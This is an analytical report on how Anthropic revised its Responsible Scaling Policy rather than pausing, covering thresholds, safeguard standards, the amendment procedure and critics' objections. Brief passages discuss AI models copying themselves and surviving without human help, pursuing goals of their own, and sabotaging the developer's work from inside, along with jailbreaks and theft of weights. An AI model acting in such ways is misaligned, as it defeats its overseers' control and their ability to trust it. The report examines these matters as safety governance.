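# Amending Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Instead of Pausing

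## The policy, its thresholds and what a pause would mean

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, will manage catastrophic risks from those models. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily and can rewrite it, which it had done eight times by July 2026.

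Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to having certain protections in place if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, and to pausing if those protections were missing. When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and described it as a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both.

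A pause in training means that the company stops building a more capable model, while a pause in deployment means that it withholds an existing model from customers or withdraws it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise as covering both. The detailed rules treated them separately, though, and a company following those rules could have had to pause one without the other.

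### How a threshold called for a safeguard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, was the last version to contain the halt. It used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the existing safeguards stop being enough. The weapons threshold was called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To judge that, Anthropic compared what these people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

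Anthropic admitted in the footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it considered sensitive and planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The published definition therefore explains the general idea of the threshold but doesn't give outsiders enough detail to check whether a model has crossed it.

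A model at CBRN-3 needed ASL-3 safeguards. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards that combines a Deployment Standard against misuse of the model and a Security Standard against theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. Until then, all of Anthropic's models had been at ASL-2. At that level, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains, the company trained its models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defended the weights against opportunistic thieves.

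ASL-3 set stricter requirements for both deployment and security. For the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that several layers of defence would hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. Testers acting as realistic attackers had to be highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the model consistently, and the company had to be able to find and fix any successful jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) quickly enough that it would not meaningfully help an attacker. For the Security Standard, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against a defined list of attackers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have, or can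 request, access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its staff in security or related work to meet the standard.

The policy required Anthropic to test a model comprehensively once it was notably more capable than the last one tested in full, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. "Notably more capable" meant a fourfold rise in Effective Compute, a measure that expresses performance gains as the extra training compute that would have produced them. After testing, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was still well short of the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

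Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) that it had put ASL-3 in place for Claude Opus 4. It said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. In the one case where ASL-3 came into use under the old design, then, the trigger was doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

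Anthropic set three more thresholds in version 2.2. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. AI R&D-4 covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It required the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, fitting roughly two years' worth into one. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified in detail. It promised to specify the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

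### Who made the decisions

The chief executive officer (CEO), Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The RSO is the staff member who carries out the policy, makes judgment calls about its wording, and proposes changes to it with the CEO. The Board of Directors approves changes to the policy after Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under version 2.2, the Board and the Trust both saw the CEO and RSO's decisions before Anthropic went ahead with a deployment.

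A special class of stock also generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the Board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Amodei is one of the directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trustees' current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader.

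### What version 2.2 required when the safeguards were late

Anthropic had promised that if it found a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the full safeguards were in place. The policy set out how to do this, and did not require Anthropic to switch anything off at once.

Anthropic could begin with interim measures. The CEO and the RSO could approve a substitute that was faster or simpler to put in place, provided it gave the same level of assurance as the missing standard. Anthropic's examples for deployment were blocking some of the model's responses, handing a dangerous subject area over to a less capable model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Its example for security was keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that met the ASL-3 standard. The two officers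 had to share their plan with the Board and the Trust but did not need approval from either. If several substitutes were safe enough, Anthropic said it would choose the one that changed least for customers.

If no interim measure could adequately reduce the risk, the policy called for stronger restrictions. Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold, and could restore it once it met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the weights, destroying the product of an expensive training run. Anthropic wrote that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary" given the interim options.

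Under a separate rule, Anthropic would not train models with "comparable or greater capabilities" to the one that required the ASL-3 Security Standard. It would compare each new model with that one during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If the new model's Effective Compute matched or exceeded the other's, Anthropic would pause its training until it had implemented the Security Standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the model.

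A footnote narrowed this rule considerably by letting training continue once Anthropic met the Security Standard, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. If the filters against misuse were late but the weights were secure, Anthropic could have kept training larger models while it withheld the flagged one or ran it under interim measures. If the protection of the weights was late, it would have had to stop any training run whose model became as capable as the flagged one, though it could still have worked on weaker models. Under version 2.2, a required pause in training therefore depended on whether Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard, so the definition of that standard determined how close a pause was.

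The policy allowed interim measures in place of ASL-3 for an existing model, but its training rule mentioned only the Security Standard. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have used interim measures to keep the flagged model in service, but not to train a more powerful one. On a looser reading, measures that gave the same level of assurance would have allowed both. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the RSO or the CEO where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify it in the next update.

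The procedure also covered only ASL-3. For a model that needed ASL-4, Anthropic had promised in general terms not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but it had not written equivalent steps.

The halt still matters. Deleting weights and stopping a training run would be real sacrifices, and Anthropic put both in writing. It also promised to warn people inside the company that such pauses might come and to run exercises for them. But the halt applied only if a series of alternatives fell short, and the officers who would have had to order it also judged whether those alternatives were good enough.

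### The versions

The dates and contents below come from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from the list of versions on Anthropic's website (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version; introduces AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds and required safeguards as separate concepts; revises testing rules and safeguard requirements |
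| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds the CBRN-4 threshold and splits the AI R&D threshold into two levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changes which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard covers |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; introduces Frontier Safety Roadmaps (public safety goals) and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the automated R&D threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
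| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revises the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the automated R&D threshold again; changes the scope of Risk Reports and staff access to them |

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on the day it took effect, removed the general duty to pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in certain situations, depending on how far along its competitors are and how well they manage their own risks.

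### Finish, pause or rewrite

When a threshold is near and the safeguards are behind schedule, Anthropic can finish the safeguards in time, as it did before Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model did not need ASL-3, and that the company started work on the standard because it expected near-future models to be more likely to need it. If the work is not done in time, Anthropic can pause training, deployment or both. Or it can change the policy's text, by moving the threshold or redefining the standard, so that the model and its existing safeguards comply. This report examines how often Anthropic has changed the text when a threshold or deadline was close, and what could have prevented those changes.

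In version 1.0, Anthropic said the policy would evolve, and in a footnote to version 2.2 it named a case in which it might lower the required safeguards. It might do so if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

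An amendment changes the policy's wording and has an entry in the changelog. The RSO or the CEO can also interpret the existing wording, for instance by deciding whether a model's test results fall far enough below a threshold. Either an amendment or an interpretation can let the company avoid a pause, but an interpretation is harder to see from outside.

Such a change can be "lawful" in two senses. It is lawful under the policy if Anthropic follows the policy's own procedure, in which the CEO and the RSO propose a change and the Board approves it in consultation with the Trust. It is lawful in the ordinary sense if no statute or other public rule forbids it. An amendment could follow the policy's procedure and still be illegal if a statute required something the Board had voted to drop. Anthropic could also breach its policy without breaking the law by ignoring a promise in the RSP that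 no law obliges it to keep.

GovAI notes that frameworks like the RSP served as a foundation for regulation in several places, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its own plain sense, and handles the statutory definitions in laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents. A Board vote to reword a threshold in the RSP therefore does not determine what those laws require of Anthropic.

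## How Anthropic amends the policy, and why an amended policy is not a broken one

Anthropic can change any part of the RSP by following a short procedure that it wrote into the policy. The procedure specifies who has to agree to a change and when the public can see it. It doesn't limit the content of a change, so Anthropic can use it to add or remove a threshold.

### The procedure in version 3.4

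The eighth item in the governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers amendments. The CEO and the RSO propose a change, and the Board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

Under this wording, the Trust advises on amendments but has no vote. It has more power over Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular public assessments of the danger from its models. The Trust must approve the outside experts who review these reports, as well as any report in which Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models make its own share of the risk relatively small. The Trust could therefore refuse to approve such a report, but it has no right to refuse a change to the thresholds the report applies.

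Anthropic has to record what it changed in the policy but doesn't have to explain why, though it usually does. The changelog entry for version 3.4, for example, lists five changes and explains most of them. The entry for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, is two sentences long and links to a separate announcement. In late May 2026, Anthropic's website offered redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest revisions. Readers had to compare those two with the earlier text themselves.

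### How the rule has changed since 2023

| Version | Who proposes | Who approves | When the new text must be public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | Not specified | Board, after consulting the Trust | Before Anthropic implements the change |
| 2.0 and 2.2 | CEO and RSO | Board, in consultation with the Trust | Before the change takes effect |
| 3.0 and 3.4 | CEO and RSO | Board, in consultation with the Trust | On or before the day the change takes effect |

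The main steps for amending the policy have barely changed, apart from a small difference in timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was the first version to let Anthropic publish a change on the day it takes effect.

The bigger difference is in the text around the rule. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests. It could also imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote, it refused to use the dangers of other companies' language models to excuse the dangers of its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

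Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaces the emergency passage with the footnote under which a rival's unsafe model might be a reason to lower the required safeguards. The amendment rule in version 3.4 contains neither.

Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to pause training while it made some amendments. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write new tests, but it had to update the policy before it resumed training. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level in an updated policy and put its security measures in place.

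In version 2.0, Anthropic took the specific tests out of the policy. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. From then on, staff could replace a test without amending the policy.

GovAI lists regular updates among the procedural commitments in version 1.0 of the policy. Anthropic had therefore promised to revise it, although that leaves open what kinds of revision people could reasonably expect.

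### What the rule doesn't prevent

Version 3.4 has no notice period, so Anthropic can publish a new threshold and start using it on the same day, without giving outsiders time to object. The older wording wasn't much stricter, since Anthropic could have met it by publishing the text the evening before.

Anthropic is also free to change the text while it is testing a model. A complete freeze would have caused problems under version 2.2, because whenever Anthropic moved a model to stronger safeguards, it had to update the policy to add any thresholds for which those safeguards would not be enough. A narrower rule could have allowed these additions and blocked looser wording until testing was over, but Anthropic has not adopted one.

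No rule stops Anthropic from rewording a threshold so that only a more capable model would reach it. The closest thing to such a rule is Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, and to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This promise does restrict Anthropic from weakening those protections, but it doesn't cover the thresholds, and the Board can amend it like any other sentence in the policy.

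Finally, Anthropic doesn't have to check a model against wording it has just replaced. In its Risk Reports, it has to discuss whether its models have crossed the current thresholds, how its safeguards have changed, and which of its published safety goals it has missed, but not whether a model that passes today would have failed under the previous version. Outsiders can compare the two texts, but they often won't know enough about the model or its safeguards to tell.

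### The Roadmap's rule about lowering goals

Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has kept a separate document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It can change the goals, but it says it will strive not to revise them "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". It hopes this expectation will push staff to finish difficult work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

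The promise is soft because Anthropic only has to "strive", and it could lower a goal it was failing to meet if it also had another reason. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Readers can still check how Anthropic treats the goals, because it has to discuss any changes to the Roadmap, and any goals it missed, in its Risk Reports. It also moves goals to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after it completes or "meaningfully modifies" them.

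One archived goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and reported completing it on 6 October 2026. The archive keeps the original wording and deadline, so readers can compare the result with what Anthropic first promised. Because Anthropic met this goal, we can't infer from this case what it would do if it were about to miss one.

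Version 3.4 lists the same goal among the measures Anthropic plans to take for the automated R&D threshold, which covers AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The promise about lowering goals therefore applies to some of the safeguards for that threshold, but Anthropic has made no equivalent promise about the threshold itself.

### Four things an amendment can change

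Several parts of version 2.2 determined whether it required a pause, and amending any one of them could prevent a pause.

Anthropic can amend the policy by changing a threshold. In version 2.0, it decided that a model's early ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, but would lead to more testing instead. Changing one threshold can also affect several other rules. Version 3.4 uses the automated R&D threshold to define a "highly capable" model. That definition helps determine when Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report, and when it must delay development because of how it compares with its competitors.

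Anthropic can also keep the threshold and change the safeguard standard. In version 2.0, it removed a commitment from the ASL-2 Security Standard to protect models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic's reason was that the models it stored at that level had not reached dangerous capabilities.

A change to a definition or a note about scope is easier to miss. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer required the company to defend against some insiders. The threshold and the standard's name stayed the same.

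The last possibility is to keep thresholds but change the duty that follows from reaching one, as Anthropic did in the February 2026 rewrite.

Many amendments don't weaken the policy, and a single revision can strengthen some parts while weakening others. Version 2.1 added a weapons threshold, but it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. A change weakens the policy if any model or practice that would have failed the old wording would pass the new one.

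### Amendment, interpretation and noncompliance

Interpreting the policy, or ignoring it, differs from amending it in who makes the decision and in what outsiders can see.

| | What happens to the text | Who decides | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment | It changes from a stated date | The CEO and RSO propose, and the Board approves after consulting the Trust | A new version and a changelog entry |
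| Interpretation | It stays the same | Usually the RSO, or the CEO and RSO together | Whatever Anthropic publishes about the decision |
| Noncompliance | It stays the same, but the company doesn't follow it | Nobody has authority to approve it | A notice, if Anthropic chooses to publish one |

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold for automating entry-level research. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had crossed it, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In making this decision, Anthropic interpreted the threshold without changing its wording. Because of the uncertainty, it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

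An interpretation of the policy can also go against Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI progress. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Version 3.4 already allowed this, because its definition covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

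The more specific the policy's text is, the less room Anthropic has to interpret it. Anthropic has to amend a fixed list of tests if it wants different ones, but it may never need to reword a general requirement to make a strong case for safety.

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of the policy in October 2024, it reported some instances of noncompliance. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk from these failures was minimal. The new version allowed six months between rounds. Anthropic still counted the earlier tests as late, but the same gap between future rounds would comply with the policy.

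In another case from the same review, Anthropic had replaced the tasks in one of its tests without updating the policy. Version 1.0 was ambiguous about whether this required an update, so the change could have been either a permitted judgment or a missed amendment. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in the next version.

Under version 3.4, staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously, and Anthropic has to investigate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. An employee who thought an amendment was dangerous could raise a safety concern, but wouldn't be reporting a breach if the officers and the Board had followed the amendment rule.

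### A hypothetical example

A hypothetical company has a policy with the same wording as version 2.2. On 1 September, it finishes testing Model A and can't show that the model is far enough below the weapons threshold, so it has to treat the model as having crossed it.

The company has all the ASL-3 safeguards except one. The Security Standard requires "ongoing and effective monitoring" to detect threats to the model's weights, and the company has not yet installed the monitoring on its research computers. Engineers expect to finish by 1 December. Until then, the company moves Model A's weights to an isolated network that meets the standard. But it is training the larger Model B on the research computers, and Model B will match Model A's Effective Compute on 20 September.

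The company could move more engineers to the project and complete the monitoring early, on 17 September. The CEO and the RSO would then decide that the company meets the standard and that the standard is sufficient for Model B, and they would inform the Board and the Trust. Training would continue past 20 September, and the company would have followed its policy.

If the work takes until December, the company could pause, as the original text requires. It would stop training Model B on 20 September and resume about ten weeks later, once the monitoring is running. Companies can also delay training without being required to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic did this in late 2026, and that Amodei described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety.

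The company could instead amend the policy. On 8 September, the CEO and the RSO propose a sentence that would require monitoring only on computers that serve customers. The Board consults the Trust and approves the change on 16 September. The company publishes the new version on 18 September, and it takes effect the next day. The two officers reassess the safeguards, find that they meet the new standard, and let training continue.

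In this last case, the research computers are no better protected on 19 September than on 1 September. The company would have failed the standard on 18 September and passes one day later because the standard changed.

Anthropic might even be able to continue training without an amendment. The RSO could decide that monitoring most of the company's computers already counts as "effective", and there would be no new version of the policy for outsiders to notice.

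### Why the new text decides

In the example, the company has to meet the standard in force when it continues training. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 keeps an old standard in place for a model the company has already tested, so once the amendment takes effect, the officers have only the amended text to apply. An outside reviewer would check whether the right people had proposed and approved the change and whether the company had published it in time, and would find that both were true.

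The amendment wouldn't excuse anything the company did earlier, because neither policy has a clause making amendments retroactive. If Model B had matched Model A on 15 September and the company had kept training it, it would have been violating the rule for four days.

Whether Anthropic kept its word is a separate question from whether it followed its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic can reply that it reserved the right to amend the policy from the first day, so anyone relying on the promise to pause could have known that it might change. But in version 1.0 Anthropic also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and it discussed substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. Someone who trusted that description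 has a fair complaint about the removal of the pause, even if the Board followed every step of the procedure.

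## The revisions made before ASL-3 was activated, October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic revised the RSP three times in the eight months before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 changed one of the triggers for those safeguards and made testing for the triggers less frequent. Version 2.1 dropped a promise about preparing for the level after ASL-3. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before Anthropic put it into effect.

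### Version 2.0: a threshold becomes a checkpoint

Under version 1.0, a model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic called this autonomous replication and adaptation, and tested for it with a list of tasks. A model crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, quotes this rule in *Responsible Scaling* and objects that it is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Still, anyone who had the results could check them against a numerical threshold.

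Version 2.0 (15 October 2024) replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but it wouldn't have to apply them. It promised only that by then it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard.

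This change weakened the policy, because a model that passed half the replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 under the old text but could stay at ASL-2 under the new one. The same revision added a threshold, requiring stronger safeguards, for models that can significantly advance AI development. But Anthropic describes the checkpoint as an earlier, less capable stage than that threshold, so the trigger for stronger safeguards now came later for this kind of ability.

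Anthropic explains in the changelog that it chose the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By the time of the revision, it believed that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, would not need ASL-3. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the whole revision as "more flexible and nuanced".

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the new policy was too flexible. Anthropic no longer fixed its tests, safeguards or responses to test results in advance, and the critic asked why it needed more room for judgment rather than less when it had another year's information about the risks. The critic also complained that Anthropic had downgraded the replication threshold without explaining why.

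The changelog only partly answers that last complaint. It gives Anthropic's conclusion that early replication abilities don't call for ASL-3, but not the evidence or analysis behind it. Anthropic defended the added flexibility better, arguing that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or set off an alarm well before the real danger. In exchange, it now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The weakness is that Anthropic's own officers decide whether the case is good enough, whereas a cutoff score of 50% leaves them much less to decide.

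### Three days late, three months longer

The late tests were one of four shortfalls that Anthropic listed in its review of the policy's first year, published with version 2.0.

| What went wrong | Anthropic's explanation | What it did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | Staff used the time to improve the tests | Extended the interval to six months |
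| It replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy | The old wording was ambiguous, and the new tasks gave stronger evidence | Resolved the ambiguity in the new text |
| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers | The risk of badly underestimating the models was low | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one subject weren't designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale | Nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence | Dropped the specific margin from the policy |

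In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule, with or without also changing its practice. It changed only its practice in response to the missing techniques.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because, it said, a three-month cycle had pushed staff to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The third row of the table supports this, since a rushed team is more likely to leave out basic techniques, and a test without them understates what a model can do. But a three-day overrun is a weak reason to extend the interval by three months, because a few extra weeks would have covered it.

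The drawback of the longer interval is that a model in use can keep improving, through fine-tuning and better prompting, for up to six months before Anthropic has to test it fully again. A fourfold rise in Effective Compute would still trigger a test sooner, and the RSO could order one at any time. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it could not measure them directly, so it did not base either the three-month or the six-month interval on an estimate of how fast they build up.

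Neither the review nor the changelog gives a model's score on the old replication tasks. They therefore don't show whether any model was close to the threshold when Anthropic removed it, and version 2.0 is weak evidence of a company dodging a safeguard. It's better evidence of a habit. When Anthropic found that it could not follow a rule to the letter, its usual remedy was to loosen the rule, and one of the two lessons it drew from the year was that its policies needed more flexibility. (The other was that it needed to track its compliance better.)

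### Version 2.1: the promise to define ASL-4

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". A company that writes its next set of limits early can't fit them to a model it has already built.

Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time Anthropic moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so a rule that assumed they did would add needless complexity. This reasoning has some merit, because since version 2.0 the ASL numbers had described sets of safeguards rather than models, and different thresholds could require different combinations. AI R&D-4, for example, required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

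The replacement has a later deadline, though. Anthropic had originally promised to have its tests for the next level ready before it reached the current level. Under the new promise, it adds any missing thresholds "in parallel with" the upgrade, when it already has a model that may need them.

The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the change when Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he argued that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without meeting a condition it had set in 2023. He accepted that a company may update its safety plan when it learns something new, but he wanted a clear line between clarifying a detail and going back on a commitment.

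He also objected to how Anthropic had disclosed the change. On the web page where it lists revisions, Anthropic called version 2.1 "minor updates" and described the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but did not mention the promise it replaced. Anthropic did report the promise's removal in the changelog at the back of the policy document, and Lovely amended his article to say that a document linked from the page discussed it.

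An Anthropic spokesperson first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Another critic, who had made the same accusation online, withdrew it and apologised when someone pointed this out.

The thresholds were fairly specific. Anthropic had added CBRN-4 in the same revision that dropped the promise. Anthropic says a model reaches that threshold if it can help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to the work of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic used a calculation. It estimated that effective training compute had grown by about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' progress in one year would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

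Lovely answered that the original promise had covered more than thresholds. Anthropic had also promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level. The policy did not include them. On ASL-4 safeguards, it contained only a sentence saying that the security standard would protect against theft by state-level attackers and a promise of more detail later.

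Lovely is right about the tests, though Anthropic's account of the thresholds is also correct. Published tests matter because they let outsiders see in advance what result would count as a warning. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and concluded that it didn't need ASL-4, but the company chose the tests and judged the results under a policy that no longer specified the tests or what result would count as a warning.

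A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely reposted the article, suggested that Anthropic might not have technically broken its 2023 promise. If it had activated ASL-3 only provisionally, perhaps it had not yet "reached" ASL-3. This made no difference to compliance, because Anthropic had removed the promise on 31 March, seven weeks before the activation. Anthropic explains that after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, it decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It doesn't say when it decided this, but if it was before 31 March, Anthropic removed the promise knowing that it was about to apply.

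### Version 2.2: which insiders count

Lovely's complaint concerned a level that Anthropic had not reached. Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) concerned the standard that it was about to apply.

The ASL-3 Security Standard lists "internal employees" among the people who might steal a model's weights, and a footnote qualifies the phrase. Anthropic originally promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled staff under a government's control. In the revised footnote, it promised controls only against "basic" insiders, those who neither have access to systems that process model weights nor can request it temporarily. All other insiders count as "sophisticated" and fall outside the standard.

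| Who might steal the weights | Within the standard in version 2.1? | Within the standard in version 2.2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee with no access to systems that process weights | Yes | Yes |
| An employee who has access to those systems or can request it | Yes, as part of "most insider risk" | No |
| An employee under a state's control who is not highly sophisticated | Yes, as part of "most insider risk" | No |
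| A highly sophisticated employee under a state's control | No | No |

Insiders are classed as "sophisticated" here based on their access, regardless of skill. A junior engineer who can ask for an hour on the right machine qualifies, while even a highly skilled hacker in the finance department is classed as a basic insider.

The new footnote leaves out staff who can request access to the model weights, so Anthropic no longer promised that its defences would stop them. It did keep defences against them. By Anthropic's account, one of its main ASL-3 controls requires any employee who needs to reach the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

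Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that called for the standard. For the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably across many requests) than through theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, it worried that a model would sabotage Anthropic's work from the inside, which doesn't require theft.

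### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the amendment on 23 May, the day after the launch. He doubted that it was a "minor revision", as Anthropic had called it, because the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. If the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

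He then argued that Anthropic could not stop guarding against these insiders and still be well protected against the outsiders on its list. Organised criminals often break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If a company can't stop an employee from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal who is logged in as that employee.

Anthropic lists stolen passwords, infected laptops and coercion of employees among the attacks it prepared for, and says the second approval makes a single hacked account less likely to expose the weights. Some defences stop a hacker without stopping the employee. For example, a criminal in another country may have the password but not the physical key. But once the criminal has taken over a session that the employee has already opened, it is hard to distinguish the criminal from the employee.

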